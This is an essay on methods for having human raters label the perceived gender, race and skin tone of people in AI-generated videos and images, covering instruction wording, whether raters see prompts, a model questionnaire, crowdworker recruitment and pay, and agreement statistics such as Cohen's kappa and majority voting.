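Two raters given the same video of a doctor and the same list of categories can still answer different questions. One may record how the doctor looks, while the other guesses a label from the occupation or from the gender the prompt asked for. Good instructions make it obvious that raters should record how the person looks.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) published their full instructions in *A Friendly Face*. They wanted to know whether image generators default to stereotypes when a prompt names a trait but no gender, age or skin colour, as in "portrait of a powerful person". They used 16 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "poor" and "wealthy", with 12 images per adjective and 24 more of just "a person", for a total of 408 images from each of three generators. The three authors labelled all of the images.

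The instructions tell raters that the people are not real, that only the "perceived, surface characteristics" matter, and that they should answer quickly from their first impression. Of the four gender answers, "gender neutral" is for someone who could pass as either male or female, or as neither, and "no gender information" is for someone whose gender the rater cannot determine, for example because the face is hidden.

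Each answer is defined by how the person "would likely be perceived", and Fraser and colleagues had an average viewer in mind. A rater who sees a woman but suspects that most people would see a man should therefore answer "male". For gender, Boston University's *AI-Generated News Headline Image Codebook* instead states in a footnote that the answers represent only the annotator's own views. This is better for a majority vote, which is supposed to combine three raters' perceptions, not their guesses about the majority. Asking for guesses could also raise agreement even if the raters' own perceptions were no more alike.

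The codebook comes from *DebiasPI*, a study by Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025). They used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to illustrate 200 invented headlines about career success that gave no name, gender or race. Four raters labelled images from the project.

### Screening questions

The Sora study's screening question about a "recognisable person" could mean a recognisable human figure or a visible face. A pilot seen from behind would count under the first reading but not the second.

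A hidden face should not necessarily end the questions. Fraser and colleagues give it as an example of "no gender information". In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, which describes the 100,000-photograph MIAP dataset, Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) let raters choose "predominantly feminine" or "predominantly masculine" even when they could not see the person's face. Their rule is better for a study of bias, because ordinary viewers will also perceive a long-haired figure in a dress, seen from behind, as a woman. Hidden faces are also more common in some jobs than in others. If the screening question removed every welder in a mask, the measured share of women among welders would depend on the few shown without one.

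It is therefore safer to screen only for whether there is a person and to record visibility separately. Raters using the Boston University codebook record whether the head, face and clothing are all in view, whether any part of the face is distorted, and whether lighting, contrast or blurriness makes it difficult to identify race, gender or age. The last question separates a bad picture from an ambiguous-looking person, but it comes too late, after raters have had to choose a race from a list with no way to abstain. A "yes" also doesn't show which of the three attributes was hard to identify. It would be simpler to let raters abstain and ask them why they could not tell.

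### Which person to label

When several people are in view, the screen has to specify which one to label. Wan and Chang identified the person by role and position, for example "the CEO on the left". "The person on the left" would have been enough and would not have reminded raters which person was meant to be the CEO. Position works less well in videos, where people move about.

The MIAP raters drew a box around every person and then labelled each one. Drawing boxes takes longer, but it makes clear whom each label describes. It also requires a rule about people in the background. *Data Cards* (2022), which documents the same dataset, reports that people with an "unknown" label typically had smaller boxes. Of the people whose gender and age raters labelled, only 17.2% took up less than 1% of the image. Setting a minimum size before labelling starts would spare raters many figures they could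 not judge.

When a video generated from a prompt about a doctor shows several people, someone has to decide which one is the doctor. If it shows a man and a woman in scrubs, a researcher may pick the man because he looks more like a doctor, which introduces a stereotype into the data before any rater sees the video. One solution is for a colleague who knows the prompt to outline the person performing the action it describes. If two people qualify, the colleague outlines both and raters label both.

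A rule to label only the main person can also hide a bias. In one of Bonna and colleagues' experiments, 93 of 200 images had two panels, with the person before success on one side and after it on the other. In 14 of these, the two figures differed in skin tone, and the successful one was lighter every time. If the direction were random, all 14 would agree only about once in 8,000 tries. With one label per image, nobody would have noticed this pattern. For later experiments, the researchers asked the generator for a single person facing forward. Such images are much easier to label but can't reveal this kind of bias.

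### Whether raters see the prompt

Raters should not see the prompt before they record gender and race, because a word like "doctor" suggests a gender.

Psychologists have tested how words affect the perception of faces. Serafini and Pesciarelli (2025), in *The influence of gender stereotypical primes on the neural processing of words*, showed participants Italian words with a stereotypical gender, such as *badante* ("caregiver"), and then a face to classify as male or female. These words affected how quickly participants responded. In *Associative and Identity Words Promote the Speed of Visual Categorization*, people classified female faces faster after a word like "skirt" than after one like "beard". These effects on speed show that the words interfere with the judgement, but not that they change the answer.

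In the *Looking the Part* experiments, participants classified the race of faces blended from White to Black in 13 steps, each wearing either business clothes or a janitor's uniform. They were more likely to answer "Black" when the face was shown with the uniform. Going by the published coefficients, the difference was only about three or four percentage points for the most ambiguous faces. A job title on the labelling screen might have a similar effect, though it would be text rather than part of the picture.

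Even text that doesn't mention gender or race can affect how people describe a picture. In *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Otterbacher (2018) paid online workers to describe photographs of bartenders, firefighters and police officers in their own words. Some workers also saw three "popular tags", always "smile", "strong" and "clever". The tags increased the stereotyped differences in the descriptions. Free descriptions leave more room for this effect than a choice between "man" and "woman".

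None of these experiments compares labels for the same generated people with the prompt shown and hidden, but a hypothetical example shows how seeing the prompt could skew the results. Suppose 30 videos of doctors show 24 clear men, two clear women and four people who could be either. If raters who don't know the prompt label half of the unclear figures as women, the measured share of women is 4 out of 30, or 13%. If seeing the word "doctor" leads raters to label all four as men, the share falls to 7%. Researchers could test for this with little extra effort by showing the prompt to only half of their raters.

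Showing raters the prompt makes sense in a study of users, who type the prompt themselves and whose perceptions are also influenced by it. It is a bad idea in a study that compares outputs with labour statistics, because part of the measured stereotype would then come from the raters.

The problem is worse when the prompt names a gender or race. A rater who has to say whether a video shows "a female police officer" is checking a claim instead of reporting a perception, and may say yes because of the uniform. Raters asked whether an androgynous officer is female might say yes, and so might raters asked whether the same officer is male. An open question about the officer's gender would reveal the ambiguity.

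Confirmation can also miss people. MIAP took its photographs from a dataset in which software had proposed labels, people had confirmed or rejected them, and others had then drawn boxes for the most specific confirmed labels. In one photograph the confirmed labels included "woman" and "suit" but not "man", so the men in suits got no box. When Schumann and colleagues had raters start from the people in the photographs instead of from proposed labels, the raters added missing boxes in about 30% of the images. The boxes were missing mainly because of the rule about specific labels, not because raters agreed too readily, but raters also could not confirm a "man" label that had not been proposed.

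Researchers need to know whether each video matches its prompt. The Sora raters judged this before they labelled gender and race. Moving the question after those labels would help, but asking it in a second round, once raters have labelled every video, is safer. If raters answer it for each video as they go, they will know after a few clips that the study is about jobs and will start guessing the job in the next clip.

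### What to tell raters about the study

Telling raters that the people are generated is honest and discourages them from guessing at a real person's ancestry. It may also lead some raters to look for image flaws such as extra fingers, but that seems a minor drawback, especially if the instructions are only to label how the person looks.

There is less reason to tell raters the hypothesis in advance. Wan and Chang begin their instructions by telling raters that the researchers are studying "gender fairness issues" in AI models. The Boston University codebook ends with an open question about which stereotype, if any, the image propagates. Putting this question last keeps it from affecting the labels for the first image, but raters have read it by the time they label the second. Some may then look for stereotypes, while others may avoid any answer that seems to confirm one.

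Fraser and colleagues knew their hypotheses when they labelled the images. They expected words such as "dishonest" and "threatening" to produce darker skin, but their labels for Stable Diffusion showed lighter skin for these words. Their expectations therefore did not determine the results, though they could still have influenced close calls. It is enough to tell outside raters that this is "a study of how people in AI-generated videos look", and the researchers can explain the rest afterwards.

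### Worked examples

The Boston University codebook uses photographs of public figures as examples of its categories. Prince William illustrates both light skin and the category "White", and Halimah Yacob, a former president of Singapore, illustrates both medium skin and "Southeast Asian". Raters who learn the skin tone and race categories from the same faces may well base their answer to one question on their answer to the other. Fraser and colleagues' instructions carry a similar risk, because they explain light, dark and medium skin with a "Scandinavian", an "African" and a "Filipino" person.

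The codebook defines "Indigenous" partly by self-identification and acceptance by a community, neither of which raters can see in a picture. It also has raters label the subject's "perceived gender" but the race to which the subject "belongs", where "appears to belong" would have been consistent.

Schumann and colleagues used examples to counter stereotypes. Their guidelines told raters that no single feature defines someone's gender expression, and the sample pictures included women with short hair. This makes sense for photographs of real people, whom a careless label can misrepresent. It is a drawback for generated people, because if most viewers would take a short-haired figure for a man, raters trained to question that first impression will no longer answer like most viewers.

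Barrett and colleagues went further and had participants complete a tutorial with feedback on their answers. Feedback is useful for questions with a right answer, such as which person the outline marks or what to do with a drawing. It is harder to justify for the race of a generated face, because the only "correct" answer is what the researchers perceived. Raters trained this way would agree more, but partly because they had learned the researchers' perceptions. Examples should therefore teach the rules, using cases such as a silhouette, a back view and a clip with two people, and let raters judge the faces themselves.

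### First impression or careful study

According to *Expressions of emotions in minimal face perception stimuli*, viewers can see race and gender after an exposure of about 33 milliseconds. A first impression is also closer to what ordinary viewers take away, since they don't study a face carefully before deciding.

However, stereotypes also affect first impressions. In a second experiment, *Looking the Part* tracked the mouse as participants moved it towards "White" or "Black". When they chose "White", the cursor bent further towards "Black" on the way if the face appeared above a janitor's uniform than if it appeared above business clothes. So the uniform had some influence even when the final answer went against the stereotype. Slower raters might correct for such influences, but they would also have more time to infer a job from the setting and a gender from the job.

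For gender and race, a first impression is the better default if the study is about what viewers perceive. Skin tone takes longer to judge when raters have to compare a face with ten colour swatches. Fraser and colleagues asked for quick answers throughout. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, was 0.75 to 0.92 for gender but only 0.54 to 0.64 for skin colour. They attribute the difference partly to varied lighting and to skin colours that fall between categories, so it is unclear whether more time would have helped.

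### What video adds

Human raters should usually watch the whole clip instead of looking at sampled frames, which can miss a face that appears briefly. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had AI models label 16 frames per clip, and fewer frames made the labels less stable. Sixteen evenly spaced frames from a five-second clip are about 0.3 seconds apart, so a face visible for 0.2 seconds would fall between them roughly a third of the time. Someone watching the whole clip would probably notice it.

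If a face appears only briefly, raters will want to pause the clip. A rater who steps through it frame by frame can label more people but no longer sees it as a viewer would. A reasonable compromise is to play the clip once at normal speed, collect the answers, and then allow a replay for raters who abstained. The data should include whether each answer came after a replay.

Generated people can also change during a clip, for instance when someone turns around and comes back with a different face. Suppose a figure looks like a woman in six of the 16 frames and like a man in ten. A majority vote over the frames gives "man" and hides the change. Raters who watch the whole clip might go by the first face, the last or the clearest. They need a rule, such as labelling the person as they first clearly appear, and a separate question about whether the appearance changed.

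Clothing is a legitimate cue, because the generator put it there and viewers will use it. *VisoGender* (2023), a set of labelled photographs, counts "stereotypical clothing" among the signals for perceived gender, along with the face and hair. *Face detection in contextual scenes* describes earlier findings that the scene around a face also affects how people categorise it. Researchers who want to know what the face alone conveys can show a second group of raters a cropped video, but the labels for the uncropped video should remain the main result.

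Voices are a newer complication. Sora 2 produces sound, as Sun and colleagues point out, and a voice can make a person's gender clear when the picture doesn't. In *The influence of gender stereotypes on gender judgement and impression evaluation*, Li, Fu and Sun (2025) report an experiment in which people judged gender more accurately from voices than from faces. Dialogue can also reveal gender, as when somebody calls the pilot "ma'am". Muted clips are fairer for comparing a generator that has sound with one that doesn't, but a study of what viewers actually experience should keep the sound on. The study's report has to state whether raters heard the sound.

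### A model questionnaire

The questionnaire below is for short videos, and would work for images if the lines about playback and change were removed. It is meant to be used after a colleague has outlined one person wherever several appear.

Researchers should test any such questionnaire before using it. Bonna and colleagues first tried their codebook on 40 images, which is enough to find questions that raters understand differently. Researchers should also publish the exact wording. Ten of the 50 papers on skin tone that Barrett and colleagues reviewed did not describe the labelling process at all.

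| What the rater sees | Reason |
|---|---|
| "An AI system made these clips, and the people in them are not real. Tell us how each person looks to you. Go by your first impression." | Raters report their own perception, not a guess about identity or about other viewers. The text does not mention bias or jobs. |
| The clip plays once at normal speed, without sound or prompt. Clips from different prompts come in random order. | Raters see roughly what a viewer sees. Thirty engineers in a row would give the occupation away. |
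| "Does the clip show a person?" Yes / No | "No" skips the remaining questions, so nobody has to give an empty truck a gender. A hidden face does not count as "No". |
| "Does this person look like a man or a woman?" Man / Woman / Mixed or neutral appearance / Can't answer | An androgynous person and a silhouette get different answers. |
| "Which of these groups does this person appear to belong to? Choose all that fit." The study's list / Other (please describe) / Can't answer | "Appear" keeps the question about looks. Raters can report a mixed appearance or a group that the list omits. |
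| Only after "Can't answer": "Why not?" Face or body hidden / Too dark or blurred / Visible too briefly / Distorted / I saw the person clearly but couldn't decide | This separates faults in the video from real ambiguity, and shows which attribute was affected. |
| "Did the person's appearance change so much that you would change an answer?" No / Yes, gender / Yes, race | One label per clip would hide the change. |
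| In a second round, with the prompt: "Apart from gender and race, does the clip show what this description asks for?" Yes / No / Can't answer | Researchers can identify failed videos without influencing the earlier labels. The opening phrase stops raters from rejecting a doctor for being a woman. |

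## Recruiting raters and measuring their agreement

Researchers can give the questionnaire to crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online marketplace, or to professional raters they train, or they can answer it themselves. The choice affects how much the labels cost, how independent they are, and how much the raters know about the results the researchers expect.

### Crowdworkers, trained raters and authors

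Many researchers label the images themselves. For *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), Flathers, Smith and colleagues gave Sora 2 the one-word prompt "Depression" 100 times, and two of them recorded the gender, race and age of the figures. Researchers already understand the categories, but they also know the hypothesis, and two colleagues who have discussed a project for months may agree more often than two strangers would. Fraser and colleagues, who labelled their own images, described themselves as three women in their 30s and 40s with lighter to medium skin and degrees from Western universities, so readers can judge how well they represent other viewers.

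*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) used four raters, all experts in human-centred AI, chosen to differ in gender and ethnicity. The paper credits this variety with reducing bias. That is plausible, but four raters are too few to distinguish how a gender or ethnic group sees faces from one person's habits.

Saving money is rarely a good reason for authors to do the labelling themselves. If three raters each spent 20 seconds on each of the 720 plain Sora videos, they would need 12 hours in total. At $10 an hour, they would cost $120 plus the marketplace's fee.

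Trained professionals can cost far more than crowdworkers. Schumann and colleagues spent roughly $780,000 on raters for their study of the Monk skin tone scale, hiring them by the month in five countries at rates such as about $6 an hour in India and $19 in Hungary. If every face received the planned 25 labels, each label cost about 35 cents. In *Crowdsourcing Image Extraction and Annotation* (2020), Jofre, Berardi and colleagues paid crowdworkers 4.5 to 9 cents to answer up to ten questions about a face from *Time* magazine.

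Training makes sense for skin tone because few people already know a ten-tone scale, but the raters don't have to be specialists. In Schumann and colleagues' study, the trained raters' median rating was within one tone of Ellis Monk's own for 18 of the 19 people photographed, and professional photographers did no better. Training can also change the makeup of the rater pool. *FACET* (2023), a set of labelled photographs, used raters from six countries and aimed for similar numbers from each, but the share who passed the training differed between regions.

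For perceived gender and race, crowdworkers who do not know the hypothesis are the best default, since they need instructions but little training.

### Approval, pay and test items

Crowdsourcing marketplaces let researchers restrict a task to workers with a good record. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, collected gender and skin tone labels for 28,315 people in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They accepted only workers who had completed over 1,000 tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with 98% of their work approved.

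Requiring a high approval rate, which shows that earlier clients accepted a rater's work, helps exclude careless raters but can leave a small pool of regulars. Garcia and colleagues required a "Masters" qualification, which the marketplace grants for high-quality work, and 84 raters completed their compulsory survey. Each of 35,347 people received three gender labels, so the average rater must have labeled at least 1,260 people. At that scale, one rater's habits can noticeably affect a dataset. Capping the number of items per rater would limit this effect.

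Researchers can underpay raters without meaning to. Jofre and colleagues wanted to pay $8 to $10 an hour. They timed students, who labelled 50 faces in 10 to 15 minutes, and set the pay at $2.25. Crowdworkers took 30 minutes on average, so they earned $4.50 an hour, though some may have left the page open while doing something else. It is better to time a few crowdworkers first and pay a bonus if the task takes longer than expected.

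Test items are images with known answers, hidden among the others to catch people who click at random. Zhao and colleagues prepared 57 images on which five people, including one of the authors, had agreed about the gender and whether the skin was light or dark. They put five into each task of 50 images and let raters submit their work only if they labelled all five correctly. Someone guessing between two genders and between light and dark skin would pass about once in 1,000 tries. But with only 57 test images, anyone who completed 12 tasks would have seen some of them more than once.

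The expected gender or race of a generated person is only what some earlier viewers saw, so a rater who disagrees may still be paying full attention. In Jofre and colleagues' study, crowdworkers gave the expected race for only 88% of the test faces, even though three students had agreed on every one. If each rater had a 12% chance of differing on each face, nearly half would miss at least one of five faces. If one miss were allowed, about 11% would fail.

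Strict tests on ambiguous faces would remove the raters who see those faces differently, so the labels would no longer represent the original pool. Test items should check attention and understanding of the rules, for example with a clip of an empty truck or an unmistakable bearded man. Researchers can also show the same clip twice, far apart, to see whether a rater gives the same answer.

Before looking at the results, researchers should decide which raters to exclude, and they can still pay those raters. Jofre and colleagues paid everyone who labelled faces, including people who missed test items.

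### Whether raters' own gender and race matter

In the COCO study, 77.1% of the crowdworkers were white and 63.2% were male. Zhao and colleagues checked whether this had affected the labels by comparing pairs of raters who had labelled the same person. On the six-type skin scale, same-race pairs differed by 0.870 on average and different-race pairs by 0.857. On gender, same-gender pairs differed by 0.109 on average and different-gender pairs by 0.112. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a different mix of raters would probably have given similar labels.

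This is good evidence against a large effect, since a shift of half a skin type would have been obvious, but the study could have missed a small one. If raters of one race chose skin types 0.2 lighter on average than raters of another, the average difference in mixed pairs would rise by only about 0.015, because individual answers already vary so much. That increase is close to the reported margins of error (0.009 and 0.011).

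Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*. They recruited 98 people in equal numbers from seven ethnic groups and both sexes. For each of 14 portraits, participants estimated the person's income on a slider from "low" to "high" and rated warmth, competence, status and competition. In a second experiment, 210 crowdworkers, balanced in the same way, drew boxes around cyclists, pedestrians and vehicles in street scenes.

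The effect size in the table, partial eta squared, is the share of the variation between raters that is associated with their ethnicity, after setting aside the other factors. With seven groups and so few raters, this share is above zero even when ethnicity has no effect, so the table includes the average value expected by chance.

| What raters judged | Effect size of rater's ethnicity | Average from chance alone | p-value |
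|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Competence | 0.24 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |
| Status | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.011 |
| Competition | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.167 |
| Warmth | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Boxes: overlap with reference boxes | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Boxes: average precision | 0.11 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

The raters' sex had a small effect on competence ratings (0.04) and no significant effect on anything else. The result for boxes is surprising, because stereotypes seem unlikely to affect how someone draws a box around a parked car. Haliburton and colleagues do not settle on a cause. Ethnicity may be a proxy for another factor, such as the rater's country of residence, screen or experience with similar tasks.

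The effects on ratings of faces also vary between studies. Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues ran the portrait task earlier with different photographs, in *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*. There, the raters' ethnicity affected ratings of status and competition but had no overall effect on ratings of income or competence. Only the effect on status appeared in both studies.

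Schumann and colleagues compared raters by country instead of ethnic group. Their small test with photographers provides only weak evidence that ratings differ by country, because three of 36 comparisons were statistically significant and about two would be expected by chance. The larger experiment is more convincing, because it found significant differences between ratings from India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. But one of its tests used more than 86,000 faces, so even a tiny difference would be significant.

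These results are less contradictory than they look, partly because they concern different attributes. A portrait doesn't show a person's income, so raters have to rely on their beliefs about people who look like that, and those beliefs can vary with background. Gender usually has clear visual cues. Skin tone is visible too, but raters have to decide where one tone ends and the next begins, and people in different countries may learn different conventions.

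The second is the task and how the researchers set it up. Zhao and colleagues kept only labels from people who had passed a test on gender and on light or dark skin, which may have removed some of the differences they were looking for. Haliburton and colleagues recruited equal groups to find out whether the groups differed on average. The third is the mix of countries. Mechanical Turk workers are mostly in the United States and India, and Zhao and colleagues grouped their raters by race, so their comparison could not show a difference between raters in, say, Ghana and Hungary.

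None of these experiments tested whether raters' own race changes the race they see in generated people. It probably matters little for clear faces but could matter more for ambiguous ones, where raters have to rely on their own idea of where one category ends.

Researchers should therefore decide whose perception they want to measure. American raters are a natural choice for a comparison with American labour statistics, while a study of users around the world needs raters from several countries. In either case, researchers can ask raters for their own gender, race and country and calculate the results separately for each group. If male raters label 10% of the generated engineers as women and female raters label 11%, the gender mix of the raters hardly affects the conclusion.

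Balanced groups take effort to recruit. Of the people who answered Haliburton and colleagues' screening survey on Mechanical Turk, 63.8% were White and 2.4% were Southeast Asian. At that rate, researchers would need about 1,250 responses to find 30 Southeast Asian raters. Prolific, another marketplace, lets researchers filter people by demographic group before inviting them.

### Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

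Raw agreement is the proportion of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can be high even if the raters never look at the images, since two people who answer "man" to everything will agree 100% of the time. Agreement coefficients try to correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

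To calculate chance agreement, researchers multiply the two raters' shares for each answer and add the products. If one rater answers "man" for 60% of the videos and "woman" for 40%, and the other gives each answer for 50%, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. If they actually agree on 80% of the videos, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more raters. The formula is the same, but both terms come from different calculations. For a video with *n* raters, of whom *n*ⱼ choose answer *j*:

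agreement on one video = Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) ÷ *n*(*n* − 1)

Agreement on a video is the share of rater pairs that give the same answer. With three raters, it is 1 if all three agree, one third if only two do, and 0 if all three differ. Observed agreement is the average of this share over all videos. Chance agreement is Σ *p*ⱼ², where *p*ⱼ is the share of all answers that went to category *j*. Each video needs the same number of raters, but they need not be the same people, which suits crowdworkers who label only some of the videos.

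Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing answers, so it suits studies in which each rater sees only some of the items. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), 65 people each viewed about ten pairs of images and chose the image in each pair that showed more diverse people. Alpha was 0.73 for diversity and 0.43 to 0.44 for questions that depended more on taste.

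Like the intraclass correlation, alpha can count two close ratings as only a small disagreement. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), raters using the ten-tone Monk scale chose exactly the same tone only 38.8% of the time, but alpha was 0.935. These figures are compatible because 88% of the answers were within one tone of each other.

The choice of people to rate also contributed to the high alpha. The raters checked 100 people from each of the ten tones, so two people picked at random would usually have very different skin tones. If the calculation used squared differences, the expected disagreement was about 16.5 and the observed disagreement about 1.1. If the raters had been just as inconsistent with a group of mostly light-skinned people, with an expected disagreement of only 4, alpha would have been about 0.73.

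### Why a skewed generator produces a low kappa

Suppose two raters each label 30 videos of engineers. Each marks 29 figures as men and one as a woman, but they choose different figures as the woman. They agree on the 28 videos where both marked a man, so raw agreement is 28 ÷ 30, or 93%.

Chance agreement is (29/30)² + (1/30)², or 93.6%. This is slightly higher than the raters' actual agreement of 93.3%, so kappa is (0.933 − 0.936) ÷ (1 − 0.936), or about −0.03. Going by kappa alone, the two raters did no better than people answering at random in the same proportions. The table shows how kappa changes when the raters still disagree on two videos but the generator produces more women.

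| Both answer "man" | Both answer "woman" | Disagree | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | 2 | 93% | 94% | −0.03 |
| 26 | 2 | 2 | 93% | 82% | 0.63 |
| 14 | 14 | 2 | 93% | 50% | 0.87 |

Kappa is low in the first row because it measures how well raters distinguish the categories, and these two never agreed that anyone was a woman. But studies of bias usually measure how many of the engineers look like women, and both raters put that at one in 30. The low kappa is a reason to distrust the label of any particular "woman", but it casts little doubt on the finding that the generator draws nearly all engineers as men.

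Researchers who study biased generators will often face this problem, because a stronger bias leaves fewer people in the smaller group. If both raters label all 30 figures as men, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined, because its formula divides zero by zero.

In Flathers and colleagues' Sora 2 videos, the two coders agreed on the age group of 89% of the figures, but kappa was only 0.38 because 88% of the figures appeared to be in their twenties. These values imply that the coders would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance. Kappa was higher for race, at 0.53, but the researchers dropped race from the analysis and still reported age. A fixed minimum for kappa would have removed age first. Keeping age is defensible, since both coders judged most of the figures to be young adults.

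The simplest remedy is to report kappa with raw agreement and the number of times raters chose each answer. Researchers can also calculate agreement for each category. In the example, the raters used "man" 58 times in total, and 56 of those answers (97%) matched. They used "woman" twice, and neither answer matched.

Another remedy is to calculate kappa for all occupations together, so that the set includes more people whom viewers see as women. But this can overstate how well the raters agree on the difficult videos. If the pilots are all obviously men and the librarians all obviously women, kappa can be high even if the raters disagree about half of the few androgynous figures.

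Combining different questions in one coefficient is a worse idea, and gender and race should each have their own. The three raters in *ContextBias* (2026) answered 23 questions about sets of generated images. Their raw agreement was 0.914 and the average Cohen's kappa for pairs of raters was 0.912, which implies a chance agreement of only about 2%. That is impossible for a question with two or three answers, but it could happen if the calculation pooled all the questions, because an answer about hair can never match one about gender by chance.

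Picture quality also affects agreement. Jofre and colleagues found that pairs of raters agreed on gender for 94% of the faces of fair or good quality and 81% of the rest. For race, the figures were 75% and 64%. Blurred faces may therefore explain why raters agree less about one generator's people than another's. Fraser and colleagues suspected a similar cause when agreement in their study was lowest for Stable Diffusion, whose images looked least like photographs.

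This makes it hard to compare coefficients between studies. In *SynPAIN* (2025), a dataset of generated faces with and without expressions of pain, two raters reached a kappa of 1.00 for gender and 0.92 for race. The four experts in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* reached 0.82 and 0.74, but this doesn't show that they were worse raters, because they labelled pictures of people at work and had an "ambiguous" option for gender.

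Words such as "good" and "substantial" don't help much either, because researchers take them from conventional scales that differ. Jofre and colleagues call a kappa of 0.70 "good", but it would be "substantial" on the scale Garcia and colleagues use. A confidence interval is more useful. Researchers can calculate one by repeatedly drawing random samples from their own videos, with replacement, and recalculating kappa each time.

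### When raters share a stereotype

Even a kappa of 1 shows only that raters gave the same answers. It doesn't show that they based them on the person's appearance.

Three raters might label 30 videos of surgeons, of which ten clearly show men, ten clearly show women, and ten show someone whose mask and cap hide any sign of gender. If all three raters assume that surgeons are men, they will label the ten hidden figures "man". Kappa will be 1, and the measured share of women will be 33% (10 of 30). If they all abstained on the hidden figures instead, kappa would still be 1, but women would make up 50% (10 of 20) of the people with a gender label.

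Adding raters does not help if they share the assumption. Choosing raters with different backgrounds may reveal some shared assumptions, but men and women in many countries hold many of the same stereotypes about jobs. In Haliburton and colleagues' portrait task, the ethnicity of the person in the picture had a larger effect on income estimates (0.27) than the ethnicity of the rater (0.14).

Jofre and colleagues' results may contain a trace of the same problem. When both raters saw the face on the full magazine page, they agreed on race 77% of the time. When one of them saw only the cropped face, they agreed 71% of the time. The page may have made the face easier to read, or it may have suggested the same answer to both raters. (The two sets of magazine issues also differed, which could explain the gap by itself.)

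Researchers can check for this by showing cropped videos of the surgeons to a second group of raters. If the first group answers "man" and the second abstains, the first group inferred the gender from the scene, and researchers should not describe it as visible in the person's face.

### Using one rater per item

Some researchers use a single rater for each image, usually after a pilot in which raters agreed almost perfectly. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, generated about 2,400 photographs, storyboards and comics from prompts about two people, such as a truck driver and an optometrist. Four authors labeled the images as biased, counter-biased or neutral, with one author per image. They justified this with a pilot on 390 images, 16% of the total, in which Cohen's kappa was 0.98. With three possible labels, that means the raters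 disagreed on roughly four or five images.

A second label for every image would have changed very little if the rest were like the pilot. This does not justify using one rater for gender or race, because Park and colleagues labelled whether an image fitted a stereotype. A researcher who wants to use one rater for race needs a pilot on race, with the same categories and kind of video as the main study.

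The pilot should also include every rater who will work alone. If there are four raters, a high kappa between two of them is no evidence of how consistently the other two label. Researchers should then assign images to raters at random. If one rater labelled all the comics and another all the photographs, and the first was quicker to see a stereotype, the comics would look more biased even if they weren't.

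A single rater's slips can distort the measured share of a small group. If 30 of the people in 1,000 videos look like women and the rest look like men, a rater who presses the wrong button 2% of the time will label about 19 of the men as women and one of the women as a man. The measured share of women then rises from 3% to almost 5%. A second rater would catch most of these slips, because two people seldom press the wrong button on the same video.

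For some attributes, one rater can be enough. Flathers and colleagues used one author's labels as their data and the other's only as a check. The two agreed completely on gender, so either set of labels would have given the same result for gender. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, a single expert labelled all 3,564 people, and others checked 1,000 of them. This approach may be adequate for telling whether a group is mostly light-skinned, but less so for counting people with one exact tone, since raters chose the same tone less than half the time.

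Jofre and colleagues used two raters per face as a compromise. When the two disagreed, they kept the answer from the rater who had agreed with others more often across all the faces that rater labelled. On 1,000 faces of adequate quality, the result matched the most common answer of five raters for 97% of gender labels and 93% of race labels. This comparison is somewhat generous because the five answers included the original two. The rule also favours raters who usually agree with others, so it can hide a minority's perception.

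If researchers have the money or time for only one rater on most videos, it makes sense to have a second person label a random fifth of those videos throughout the study, without seeing the first rater's answers. Researchers can then check agreement separately for each occupation and generator. Any video on which the first rater abstains or reports a mixed appearance should go to more raters, because one person's answer is least reliable for these videos.

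## Combining the answers by majority vote

Every rater sometimes presses the wrong button or looks away. Taking a majority vote among three raters keeps one such mistake from deciding the label by itself.

### What a vote can correct

Suppose each rater gives the right answer with probability 0.9, and the raters err independently of each other. All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time. For any odd number of raters *n*, each right with probability *p*:

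probability that the majority is right = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every *k* above *n*/2

Here *k* is the number of raters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them.

| One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 78.7% |

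This is the calculation behind Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Adding voters brings the majority's chance of being right closer to 100% if each voter is right more than half the time, and lowers it if each is right less than half the time. For clear figures, most of the gain comes from the first two extra raters, which is a good reason to stop at three and spend the rest of the money on more videos.

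The theorem assumes that there is a right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such results, and it doesn't hold for a generated person. Researchers can still apply the theorem if they define the "right" answer as the one that most viewers would give. With two possible answers, a randomly chosen viewer then gives the right one more than half the time by definition, and the vote becomes an opinion poll with three respondents. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, take a similar view of judgements such as whether a comment is toxic, treating the crowd's average as the definition of the truth.

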